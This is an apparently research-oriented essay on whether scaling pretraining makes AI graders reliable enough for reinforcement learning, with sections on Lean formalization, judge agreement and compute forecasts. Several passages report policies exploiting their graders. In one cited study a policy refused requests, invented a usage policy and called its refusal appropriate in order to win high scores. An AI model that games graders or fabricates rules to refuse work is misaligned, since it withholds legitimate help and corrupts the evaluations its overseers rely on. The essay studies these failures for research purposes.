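Lean removes most of the doubt about whether a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a manuscript in OpenAI's collection that requires a certain geometric object to be two-dimensional. The formal version omits this requirement, as its documentation acknowledges. Omitting a requirement can make a result much easier to prove, for example when a paper claims that an object with two properties exists and the formal statement includes only one of them.

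A Lean proof may also cover only part of a result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined the labels on some of OpenAI's result families and found four or five whose formal proofs covered supporting lemmas or a companion result but not the main claim.

Experts make mistakes in formal statements as well. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra look for errors, and the models found mistakes in 11 translations. The models also found that another seven theorems were false as published because the papers had left out assumptions, mostly trivial ones.

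This is one of the better results for optimists, because frontier models caught errors that careful experts had missed. But comparing two versions of a short statement, as the models did here, is easier than judging a research proof, which requires following a long argument and noticing what is missing.

Lean may make more of mathematics checkable without a judge. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find its proposed Navier–Stokes solution and 17 more to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. If formalization continues to take much less time than discovery, developers could reward many research proofs with a program. They would still need a reliable way to check that the formal statements match the informal ones, and mathematicians disputed that point in the Navier–Stokes case, as Liu notes. No similar language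 exists for essays or business plans.

Answer keys also contain errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard math problems whose answers a program can check. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains FrontierMath, found errors in 42% of its 350 problems in a 2026 review, revising 135 and removing 12. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems a month before the corrected set came out. A verifiable reward is therefore only as reliable as its answer key, which stronger models can help correct.

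### Professional work

Professional tasks such as reports and spreadsheets rarely have an answer key. *MKA* (2026) breaks such tasks into pass-or-fail criteria and has an AI agent check whether the work meets them. The agent agreed with human experts on 96.2% of criteria, and the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. Such high agreement among the experts suggests that the criteria required little judgment.

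The agent disagreed with an expert about 19 times as often as another expert did (3.8% against 0.2%). We estimate from the reported kappa and pass rates that it accepted roughly 5% to 7% of the criteria that the experts marked as failed, with criteria weighted by importance.

People agree much less when they judge whole pieces of work. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from many occupations, had experts compare finished work without knowing who or what had produced it. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader trained for the purpose agreed with an expert 66% of the time.

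A better grader could score above 71%. The earlier calculation for noisy labels implies that a perfect grader would agree with a single expert 82% of the time, and that the trained grader chose the better piece about 75% of the time. These estimates ignore ties and differences in taste.

Each comparison took an expert more than an hour. A training run that needed 100,000 comparisons would require about 50 years of full-time expert work, so developers have a strong reason to use even a mediocre automated grader.

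A third comparison, in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), used business school cases. The automated score was within ten percentage points of a human score for 40% of answers, while two human scores were that close for 46.7%. Automated scores were also 6.4 points higher than human scores on average.

Yet experts who reviewed the automated grading called 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. People often approve a grade they wouldn't have given themselves, so approval is a much weaker test than independent agreement. A high approval rate could also hide leniency that a policy might exploit.

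The medical training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a grader can apply a rubric well and still reward worse answers if the rubric gives little weight to accuracy or brevity. The panel that checked those runs was also made up of models, not doctors.

### Have newer generations become better graders?

Published results suggest some improvement. *RefGrader* (October 2025) found that models struggled to predict the scores of competition proofs in a single attempt. By August 2026, inexpensive judges had kappas of up to 0.73 on olympiad-level proofs. But the two studies used different proofs, prompts and measures, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress.

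The proofs that need grading have also changed. In 2025 the hard cases were olympiad problems, and by late 2026 they were research manuscripts of dozens of pages. Even if judges get much better at grading olympiad proofs, a developer could still lack a reliable grader if the policy now writes research proofs. A judge's usefulness for training depends on how well it grades the work of models from its own generation, which has to be measured again with each new release.

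A newer model usually differs from its predecessor in pretraining, later training and tools, so a higher score wouldn't show which change caused it. The other factors can matter a lot, as two results above show. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft of a number theory proof by Liu and two co-authors. OSVerify then found an error using GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than GPT-6 Astra. Liu chose this case to illustrate the tool's strengths, so it doesn't show how often a better procedure helps more than a newer model.

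Ospanov and colleagues kept the pretrained model fixed and changed its later training. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on synthetic flawed proofs raised its kappa on such proofs from 0.02 to 0.35 when it had the reference solution and marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 when it didn't. The larger Qwen3.5-27B rose from 0.36 to 0.47 with these materials and from −0.11 to 0.06 without them. Even after the training, neither model graded much better than chance without the materials. The controlled size comparisons described earlier hold later training fixed, but they use much smaller models than those that now write research proofs.

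A grader that is better at judging finished work could still be exploited by a model trained against it. Frontier models were still exploiting scoring systems in 2026, and all the proofs and reports in these studies came from models or people that had not trained against the judges being tested.

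## How much of the improvement comes from pretraining, and how much more is coming?

Researchers can separate the effect of pretraining on grading from other effects by keeping the pretrained model fixed and changing one other thing at a time. These changes often improve grading as much as using a much larger model does, though several of the gains depend on how good the pretrained model is.

### Gains with the pretrained model held fixed

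*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown. The team, at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, turned Google's Gemma-2-27B into a judge called DeepSeek-GRM. The judge writes principles that suit the question, then uses them to criticise each answer and score it from 1 to 10.

The judge was trained in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate sampled judgments that had picked the right answer. In the second, GRPO training gave each judgment a reward of 1 if it scored the best answer highest and −1 otherwise. Average accuracy on four tests was 66.1% with general instruction training only, 68.8% after the first stage and 69.9% after the second.

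The table sets this beside results from earlier sections that also hold the model fixed.

| Addition | Model | Measure | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge training | Gemma-2-27B | Average accuracy on four tests | 66.1% | 69.9% | Liu and colleagues |
| Judge training | Qwen3-32B | Accuracy on math answers | 70% | 81% | Whitehouse and colleagues |
| 32 judgments instead of one | DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Average accuracy on four tests | 67.9% | 71.0% | Liu and colleagues |
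| Arguing for every possible grade | Gemini 3 Pro | Kappa with experts on olympiad proofs | 0.45 | 0.63 | Ospanov and colleagues |
| Code for exact checks | Llama 3.3 70B | Share of accepted agent runs that had succeeded | 53% | 99% | Froger and colleagues |
| Reference answer | Qwen3-32B | Accuracy on math answers | 70% | 87% | Whitehouse and colleagues |
| Reference solution and marking scheme | Qwen3.5-27B | Kappa on synthetic flawed proofs | −0.11 | 0.36 | Ospanov and colleagues |
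| Selected principles | Gemma-2-27B | Accuracy on hard chat questions | 59.1% | 68.0% | Liu and colleagues |

The tests differ too much for us to rank the methods. For comparison, Wang and colleagues' ten times larger reward model gained six to nine points on objective tests and about two on subjective ones. The biggest gains in the table come from giving the judge extra help, such as a reference answer or a program that checks details, but this help is also the hardest to supply for essays and research plans.

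The evidence on rubrics is the weakest. Ospanov and colleagues supplied the marking scheme with a reference solution, so we can't tell how much the scheme contributed. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o wrote the principles, and the researchers kept only those that had led it to the correct verdict. An expert writing a rubric for new work doesn't have the correct verdicts to check it against, so a rubric would probably add less than the 8.9 points gained in this test. On a test of following instructions, the same method added only 1.2 points.

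### Votes in place of parameters

DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers many times. Each time it writes new principles and a new critique, and the software shuffles the answers so that their order doesn't always favour the same one. The final score of answer i is the sum of its scores over k judgments:

S_i = S_i1 + S_i2 + … + S_ik.

Suppose four judgments give research plan A scores of 7, 8, 4 and 7, and plan B scores of 7, 6, 9 and 6. Plan B wins 28 to 26 in total. Liu and colleagues also trained a second reward model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a judgment is correct, and added up the scores from only the half of the judgments that this model rated highest. If it rates the first and third judgments lowest here, plan A wins 15 to 12.

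On the four tests, one sampled judgment was right 67.9% of the time on average. Voting raised this to 70.6% with eight judgments and 71.0% with 32. With the meta reward model, eight votes reached 72.0% and 32 reached 72.8%. But a single judgment doesn't need the randomness that sampling adds. When the judge always chose the most likely next token, one judgment scored 69.9%, so 32 votes beat it by only 1.1 points, or by 2.9 with the meta reward model.

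The small gain after eight votes is what we should expect. Suppose the error in a score has a part that all judgments share, with variance s², and a random part with variance r². The variance of the average of k judgments is then

s² + r²/k.

Averaging eight votes removes 87.5% of the variance from random grading errors, and averaging 32 removes 97%. Adding votes doesn't remove the errors they share, which are the ones a policy can learn to exploit.

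On Reward Bench, one of the four tests, Liu and colleagues found that adding up 32 judgments from the 27-billion-parameter judge worked about as well as one judgment from a judge built on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They conclude that extra computation at grading time can help more than a larger model.

This comparison is weaker evidence about pretraining than the parameter counts suggest. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Google pretrained Gemma-2-27B on 13 trillion. By the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters used per token and D is the number of training tokens, DeepSeek-V3 took only about 1.6 times as much pretraining compute as Gemma-2-27B. At equal length, 32 judgments by Gemma-2-27B take about 23 times as much computation as one by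 DeepSeek-V3, though DeepSeek-V3 needs far more memory. DeepSeek-V3 also gave only one judgment, and it might have improved with voting too.

On questions with an objectively correct answer, DeepSeek-GRM reached only 63.2%, even with 32 votes and the meta reward model. An ordinary reward model that outputs only a number, built on the same Gemma model, reached 66.7%.

### Do these methods replace pretraining?

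The selected principles replace some of the improvement from pretraining. They raised the weaker model, Gemma, by 8.9 points on hard chat questions and GPT-4o by 1.7. But Gemma with the principles still scored below GPT-4o without them (68.0% against 76.1%), and GPT-4o had written the principles.

How much judge training helps seems to depend on the pretrained model. It helped Whitehouse and colleagues' large judge far more than their small one, but in Tong and colleagues' citation study the smallest model gained most, partly by losing its position bias. Training can correct a bias like this in a small model more easily than it can add knowledge.

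Judge training now often uses reinforcement learning with a checkable verdict, so it matters how pretraining affects later reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess because they could repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, then trained them on puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A model earned a reward only if it found every correct move.

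They ran reinforcement learning from 36 pretrained checkpoints at four model sizes. Let L be a model's prediction loss after pretraining, N its parameters, T its pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The share of puzzles solved in one attempt followed

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref),

where C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term sets the level at that amount, and the second sets how much each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds.

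Both the score at the reference amount of reinforcement learning and the gain per tenfold increase improved with pretraining. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and later puzzle performance had a magnitude of 0.93 at the lowest level of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at the highest. The gain per tenfold increase rose with the logarithm of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84), and more weakly with model size. For example, if a weak checkpoint solves 30% of puzzles at the reference amount and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, while a stronger one solves 40% and gains 6, then ten times more reinforcement learning widens the gap between them from 10 points to 12.

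As compute budgets grew, the best split gave a larger share to reinforcement learning, but most of the compute still went to pretraining. Under the fitted law, reinforcement learning gets about 20% of the total for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. In the larger models, reinforcement learning did little to raise the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and additional pretraining often raised it more. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred.

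Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, using checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. These models are tiny by current standards, and the relation is linear only while performance is well below its ceiling.

The text a model is pretrained on may matter more than the model's size. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school math problems from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at this stage failed. It worked less well on competition problems, so they tried two remedies. Pretraining a model with four times as many parameters on the same text took about 300% more compute and gave higher scores, but the gain from reinforcement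 learning was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in math and reasoning to the small model's original 50 billion took about 20% more compute and made the gain from reinforcement learning substantially larger.

Neither study trained a judge. If the pattern also holds for judges, adding referee reports, code reviews and corrected proofs to the pretraining text might improve the results of judge training more than enlarging the model would. A forecast based on total compute would not account for this effect.

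### How fast is training compute growing?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run before GPT-6 Astra, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

That rate describes the models trained with the most compute, which aren't always the best ones, and it includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. If total compute rises fivefold in a year while the share for reinforcement learning goes from 10% to 50%, pretraining compute grows only 2.8-fold. Some of the underlying numbers are also indirect. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI may estimate a language model's compute from its benchmark scores, and such estimates can't be used as evidence that compute improves scores.

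OpenAI departed from the trend in 2025 with GPT-5, whose final training run probably used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. New methods for training reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of later training.

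OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, training data and computing power for experiments. Epoch expected the shift away from larger pretraining runs to be temporary. Post-training began as a tiny part of the budget, so developers could multiply it without adding much to the total cost. Once it is a large part, tripling it nearly triples the total, and developers have reason to increase both pretraining and post-training.

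The 2026 evidence fits that prediction but doesn't confirm it. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and that there are plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much went to each.

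If 100,000 of these chips each performed 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% efficiency for 90 days, the run took very roughly 8 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1.6 times Grok 4's total. The old trend of fivefold growth a year would have implied about 6.5 times Grok 4's total. But a run twice as long that used lower-precision arithmetic at twice the speed would come close to that, so the published facts fit either the old trend or a marked slowdown.

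Fivefold annual growth in training compute will be hard to sustain to 2030, even though Epoch AI expects current trends to continue until then. The same dashboard shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while if companies devote a larger share of their chips to one run or train for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Without that third, measured on a logarithmic scale, fivefold growth would fall to about 2.9-fold.

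### Ord and Nesov on the value of pretraining

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that pretraining now improves models much less than it used to. His essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), compares how much a model can learn per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Late in pretraining, each token supplies about 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning on a long math problem, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, and that result supplies at most one bit. For tasks that need a million tokens, the difference in information per token is roughly a millionfold.

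Ord cautions that these are upper limits, and that one bit about whether an attempt succeeded can be more useful than many bits about the wording of a forum comment. Still, he expects reinforcement learning to deepen the skills that companies train directly and to add less elsewhere. If so, it would do less for general-purpose graders, which need broad knowledge.

In a later reply to critics, Ord accepts that prediction loss may still fall with compute, in line with the scaling laws. But he thinks that pretraining compute, which used to grow more than tenfold a year, now grows less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase now brings smaller practical benefits, perhaps because models have already been trained on all the books. His main example is GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's compute and which OpenAI soon withdrew. He estimates that the boost from pretraining has roughly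 halved since GPT-4, and says the slump may be temporary or permanent.

Nesov thinks pretraining only seemed to pause, because the models released in 2023 and 2024 used little more of it than GPT-4 while companies were still building larger systems. He considers Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, the first models that extra pretraining made more capable, and guesses that they used 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute. Models released from 2028 to 2030 might use 900 times as much.

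Another participant in the debate, citing Nesov, claims that pretraining will matter far more than reinforcement learning. Nesov's own view is more qualified, since he thinks reinforcement learning could end up taking most of the compute, perhaps 70%, because it teaches skills that a model can't get from existing text.

Nesov and Ord disagree less than they seem to about how fast frontier training compute is growing. Nesov estimates that it grows twelvefold every two years, or about 3.5-fold a year, which is not far above Ord's "less than 3x". Part of the difference is timing, since Ord counts the models that companies have released and Nesov counts the systems they can use to train the next ones.

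They differ more on how much a tenfold increase improves a model, and GPT-4.5 is ambiguous evidence. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above it. GPT-4.5 could still have disappointed customers if the trend predicted only a modest gain and reasoning models offered more for less money. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gave a similar explanation in a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, describing pretraining as waiting for reasoning to reach the same slow returns.

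Ord lists the expense of serving very large models as one reason for the stall, but cost is a smaller obstacle for graders than for products. A company that can't profitably sell a huge model to millions of users might still afford to run it as a grader, especially if its verdicts are short compared with the attempts it grades.

### What a forecaster may assume to 2030

The estimates above imply very different totals over four years:

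| Basis for the forecast | Growth per year | Growth from 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov's estimate for pretraining from 2028 to 2031 | 2.2-fold | 24-fold |
| Growth in the computing power of new AI chips | 2.5-fold | 39-fold |
| Epoch's trend without longer training runs | 2.9-fold | 73-fold |
| Nesov's estimate for 2022 to 2026 | 3.5-fold | 144-fold |
| Epoch's trend for all training | 5-fold | 625-fold |

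It is reasonable to assume that pretraining compute for the largest models will grow 25- to 150-fold by 2030. The figure in the last row is better treated as an upper limit, because it includes reinforcement learning and exceeds what the supply of chips would allow. The useful growth may be smaller if there isn't enough text to train on. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2028 will have a quarter of the text they would ideally use, and those of 2031 a fifteenth. Better algorithms could make up for some of this shortage.

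Even growth near the top of that range may not make graders accurate enough for hard tasks. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters on roughly the same text, which takes about ten times the compute, cut the error rates that Wang and colleagues measured by about 30% on mathematics and factual knowledge and by 13% on polished wrong answers. If each further tenfold increase in compute had the same effect, a hundredfold increase would remove between a quarter and a half of the errors. But a task on which only 1% of answers are right can require a hundredfold cut in false positives, which would take about 13 tenfold increases if each cut them by 30%.

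This extrapolation is crude because it relies on results from small models choosing between two answers, and frontier models may improve faster on errors that need deep knowledge to catch. Still, a forecaster who expects reliable graders by 2030 needs a reason to think that errors will fall much faster than it predicts, or that judge training, outside checks and expert labels will provide most of the improvement.

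## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

Optimists and sceptics about larger graders would both have predicted much of what developers publish. Judges built on newer models score higher on fixed tests, policies earn rising scores from the graders they are trained against, and models keep improving at mathematics and code, where programs supply the reward. Even a spectacular exploit of a current grader does little to decide between the two views, because optimists don't claim that today's graders are safe.

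How far an observation should move a reader depends on how much more likely it is under one view than under the other:

odds after = odds before × P(observation, if optimists are right) / P(observation, if sceptics are right).

A rare kind of measurement can be more informative than many benchmark results, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose a reader gives each view a 50% chance of being right. If judges' benchmark scores had a 95% chance of rising on the optimists' view and a 90% chance on the sceptics', a rise would move the reader to only 51% for the optimists' view. If false positives on answers found by training against the grader had a 40% chance of falling tenfold on the optimists' view and a 5% chance on the sceptics', such a fall would move the reader from 50% to 89%.

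Static accuracy can even mislead about which flaws policies will exploit. Lyu and colleagues checked how well several measures, all recorded before training, separated the flaws that policies later exploited from those they didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974, the false-positive rate alone 0.937 and the judge's static accuracy 0.379. The comparison included only four judges, so the last score may be partly luck, but it gives no reason to rely on static accuracy.

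The two views differ on these measurements:

| Measurement | If larger pretrained graders are enough | If training defeats graders of any size |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate on answers found by training against the grader | Falls steeply with the grader's pretraining compute | Stays high, even if the rate on ordinary answers falls |
| How far training can go before real quality falls | Keeps growing with the grader's pretraining compute | Grows slowly or levels off |
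| The same distance when grader and policy grow together | Holds steady or grows | Shrinks |
| Results on hard prompts | Larger graders stop most exploitation there too | Exploitation continues there after it has stopped on easy prompts |
| Transfer from checkable to uncheckable tasks | Judges trained on mathematics also accept fewer bad research plans | Gains stay mostly in mathematics and similar fields |

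"Hard" has to mean hard for the policy in question. A prompt that a small policy rarely solves may be easy for a larger one, and exploitation could then stop for a reason unrelated to the grader. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives how much a judge can overrate a policy. If a is the share of the policy's answers that are right, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of right answers it rejects, then

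judge's pass rate − a = (1 − a)f − a × m.

A judge can't overrate a policy by more than 1 − a, where a is the policy's true success rate, so even a useless judge can't overrate a policy that is right 90% of the time by more than 10 points. Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter policy learn from its own verdicts on school math problems. When the policy answered without written reasoning, it was right only 20% of the time after training, but the judge passed 94% of its answers, overrating it by 74 points. When the policy could reason first and started at 84% accuracy, the judge overrated it by only 9 points. A report that training against a judge went well therefore means little unless it also gives the policy's success rate.

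To test whether grading ability transfers from mathematics to research plans, a developer would have to train a grader only on mathematical verdicts, then measure how many bad research plans it accepts. Better research plans from a policy trained only on mathematics would not be evidence about graders.

### The decisive experiment

A developer could pretrain one family of models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and turn each model into a grader, using the same labelled examples and the same training method. It would then train policies of three sizes against each grader, giving nine combinations. In three of these, the grader and the policy have the same pretraining.

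The comparison has to hold everything except pretraining fixed, because other choices can have larger effects. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge in three ways, raising its accuracy from 60.0% to 60.7%, 64.7% or 83.2%, depending on the method. The number of labels also has to match. The theory of Aouad and colleagues implies that the useful distance from the starting policy grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a grader with more labels could remain useful for longer for that reason alone.

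The developer should vary the amount of text and the number of parameters separately. Few outsiders could do this. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, needed a public model family with many sizes, many pretraining checkpoints and known token counts. They found only one, Pythia, whose largest model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Pythia is probably too weak to judge research plans, so a company with its own checkpoints would have to run the experiment.

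Equal optimization means the same prompts, the same number of attempts and the same penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In Raychev and colleagues' runs, loosening that penalty raised the best rating from under 400 to over 1,100. The developer also has to track quality through the whole run. In the same study, the overoptimized policy ended at a rating of 501, while a policy trained against the untrained version of the same judge was at 542 at that step. Comparing only the final steps would have favoured the untrained judge, although its policy had the lower peak. Ye and Benton found that the point where quality starts to fall can vary greatly between runs, so each combination needs several runs.

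The main result would be the distance d* at which real quality peaks. If G is the grader's pretraining compute and P the policy's, a simple summary is

log d* = a + b log G − c log P.

When the grader and the policy both grow tenfold, the distance d* changes by a factor of 10^(b − c). If a tenfold larger grader doubles the distance and a tenfold larger policy cuts it by 30%, growing both multiplies it by 1.4. If the larger policy cuts it by 60% instead, growing both multiplies it by 0.8. For the optimists to be right, b must be at least as large as c and stay that large as graders grow. Quality at the peak also matters, because a larger policy might gain more over a shorter distance.

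Lyu and colleagues showed how to make such a test harder to reinterpret afterwards. Before some of their runs, they recorded predictions of which flaw the policy would exploit first and in what range of steps. Both predictions were correct in all six runs with only two seeded flaws. A developer could likewise estimate b and c from the smaller models and publish a prediction for the largest before training it.

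### A small version already exists

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, crossed several judges with two policies on GSM8K, the school math problems. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer, which Wang used as a hidden reference. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers, which makes the false-positive rates comparable. For the judges from the Qwen2.5 family, these were the rates before training and in steps 101 to 150:

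| Judge | 0.5-billion policy, before | After | 1.5-billion policy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 56% | 98% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 36% | 78% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 22% | 54% |

Larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers before and after training, as optimists predict. But training roughly tripled the rate at which the largest judge accepted wrong answers from the smaller policy, and more than doubled it for the larger policy. A test on ordinary answers would have missed this increase.

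Wang also recorded when each judge was "half fooled", meaning that it accepted half of the kinds of wrong answer it would at first have rejected. If f₀ is the initial false-positive rate and f the current one, this happens when

(f − f₀) / (1 − f₀) = 0.5.

With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the 1.5-billion judge reached this point after about 19 steps and the 3-billion judge after 26. With the 1.5-billion policy, the 3-billion judge took 37 steps and the 7-billion judge 90. The judge therefore took longer to reach this point when the policy tripled in size and the judge about doubled. This is the best evidence so far that graders can keep up as both models grow, though Wang tested too few combinations to formally separate the effect of a judge's own strength from the effect of how much stronger it is than the policy.

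Lasting longer didn't make the judges useful, however. The policies' average accuracy rose by at most 4 points in each of the 12 combinations of policy and judge, too little to distinguish from chance. Wang also rewarded the policies for truly correct answers, to check that they could learn at all. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it hadn't clearly improved before. The smaller one made no clear gain even with perfect rewards, so its flat results are weak evidence about its judges.

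Judges of similar size from different families also gave very different results. Training the same small policy fooled the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge on 37% of the wrong answers it would at first have rejected, compared with 67% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 85% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge. Comparing judges across families could therefore make other differences look like an effect of scale.

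The study is far from decisive. The judges had no special training and gave one-word verdicts, the largest had 8 billion parameters, and each combination had two to four runs. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, which makes replication more valuable. The study also used school math, which has an answer key, so the same method wouldn't work for essays.

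### Why the reference can't be another language model

A policy can learn to fool even a stronger judge used in place of an answer key. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge earned excellent scores from the reference judge by refusing requests, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declaring its refusal appropriate.

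The trick worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the small policy above several frontier models. The researchers had already changed the reference's instructions to include a rule against manipulative answers. If they had looked only at the scores, the experiment would have counted as strong evidence for the optimists' view.

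Zhou found that wrong answers transfer similarly. After the 4-billion-parameter policy trained on its own verdicts, a 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 77% of its wrong answers, up from 57%. A panel of three models from different companies still accepted 55%, even though all three had to agree. Zhou also found that making the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's cut one judge's false-positive rate from 72% to 1.2%. But this method relies on comparing two final answers, and two good research plans need not match.

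### Hiding a truth that arrives later

For open-ended work, researchers can use questions whose true answers nobody knows yet. They would save the policy's answers and the grader's verdicts at many points during training, then calculate the grader's false-positive rate at each point once the true answers are known. Because the true answers are never used as a reward, the delay doesn't slow training and the policy can't learn to exploit them.

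Proofs are the most practical case. The grader judges proofs written in ordinary prose, and people and software later translate a random sample into Lean. *FaithSieve* (2026) says the Lean statement has to match the original claim and address the right step of the proof. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) warns that failing to find a Lean proof is no evidence of a wrong answer, because the translation may have failed or the search may have run out of time. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that even a check that two formal statements mean the same thing can fail because the search was too limited.

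Each proof ends up confirmed, refuted or unresolved. Suppose a grader accepted 1,000 proofs, and a year later 900 are confirmed, 20 refuted and 80 unresolved. The share of accepted proofs that were wrong lies between 2% and 10%, and leaving out the unresolved ones would hide most of that uncertainty. People also repair gaps while they formalize a proof, so researchers need to record whether the original proof worked as written.

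The developer can test research plans by running the experiments, but must include some plans that the grader rejected. Running only accepted plans shows what share of them were good, but calculating the false-positive rate requires knowing how many bad plans there were in all. The developer should also define success in advance, because a well-designed experiment can produce a disappointing result.

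Forecasts can be checked without laboratory work, but a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If an event has a true probability q and the policy forecasts p, its squared error is on average (p − q)² higher than if it had forecast q. For q = 70% and p = 60%, the average difference is 0.01 per question, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Researchers would need about 340 such questions before the average difference was twice its standard error. Forecasts are therefore better for comparing graders over many answers than for identifying which answers the graders overrated.

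Human decisions can also serve as a delayed reference. In *ProofJudge*, Caldwell (2026) tested six models as judges on 218 submissions to Mathlib, a shared library of Lean proofs. Reviewers had sent back an early version of each submission and later accepted a revised one. The models rated the accepted version higher in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases. All the proofs were formally valid, so the models were assessing clarity and style, much as they would for an essay. But Mathlib is public, so a model could have seen the accepted version in pretraining. In a comparison of graders by scale, every grader's training text should end before the truth becomes known, or newer models would gain an unfair advantage.

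A reference also has to make fewer mistakes than the grader. Among 300 answers that Wang's judges had apparently accepted in error, the program that extracted the final answer had misread 5.7%. Such mistakes hardly matter when a judge accepts half of all wrong answers, but they matter a lot when it accepts very few. Suppose 10,000 answers are labeled "wrong" but 10 of them are right, and the grader accepts those 10 and 5 that really are wrong. Its measured rate of false acceptance is 0.15%, three times the true rate. Experts can discover this by rechecking only the 15 accepted answers.

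### An illustrative extrapolation

A grader that accepts 5% of wrong answers might need to reach 0.05% on a hard task. If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute divides the false-positive rate by s, the number of tenfold increases needed is

n = log(100) / log(s),

and if compute grows g-fold a year, the wait in years is n / log₁₀(g). The table uses Epoch AI's fivefold growth rate for training compute and the slower 2.5-fold growth of the chip supply. The values of s are assumptions, not forecasts.

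| Each tenfold increase divides the rate by | Tenfold increases needed | Years at fivefold growth | Years at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 13.7 | 20 | 34 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 17 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.9 | 5.0 |

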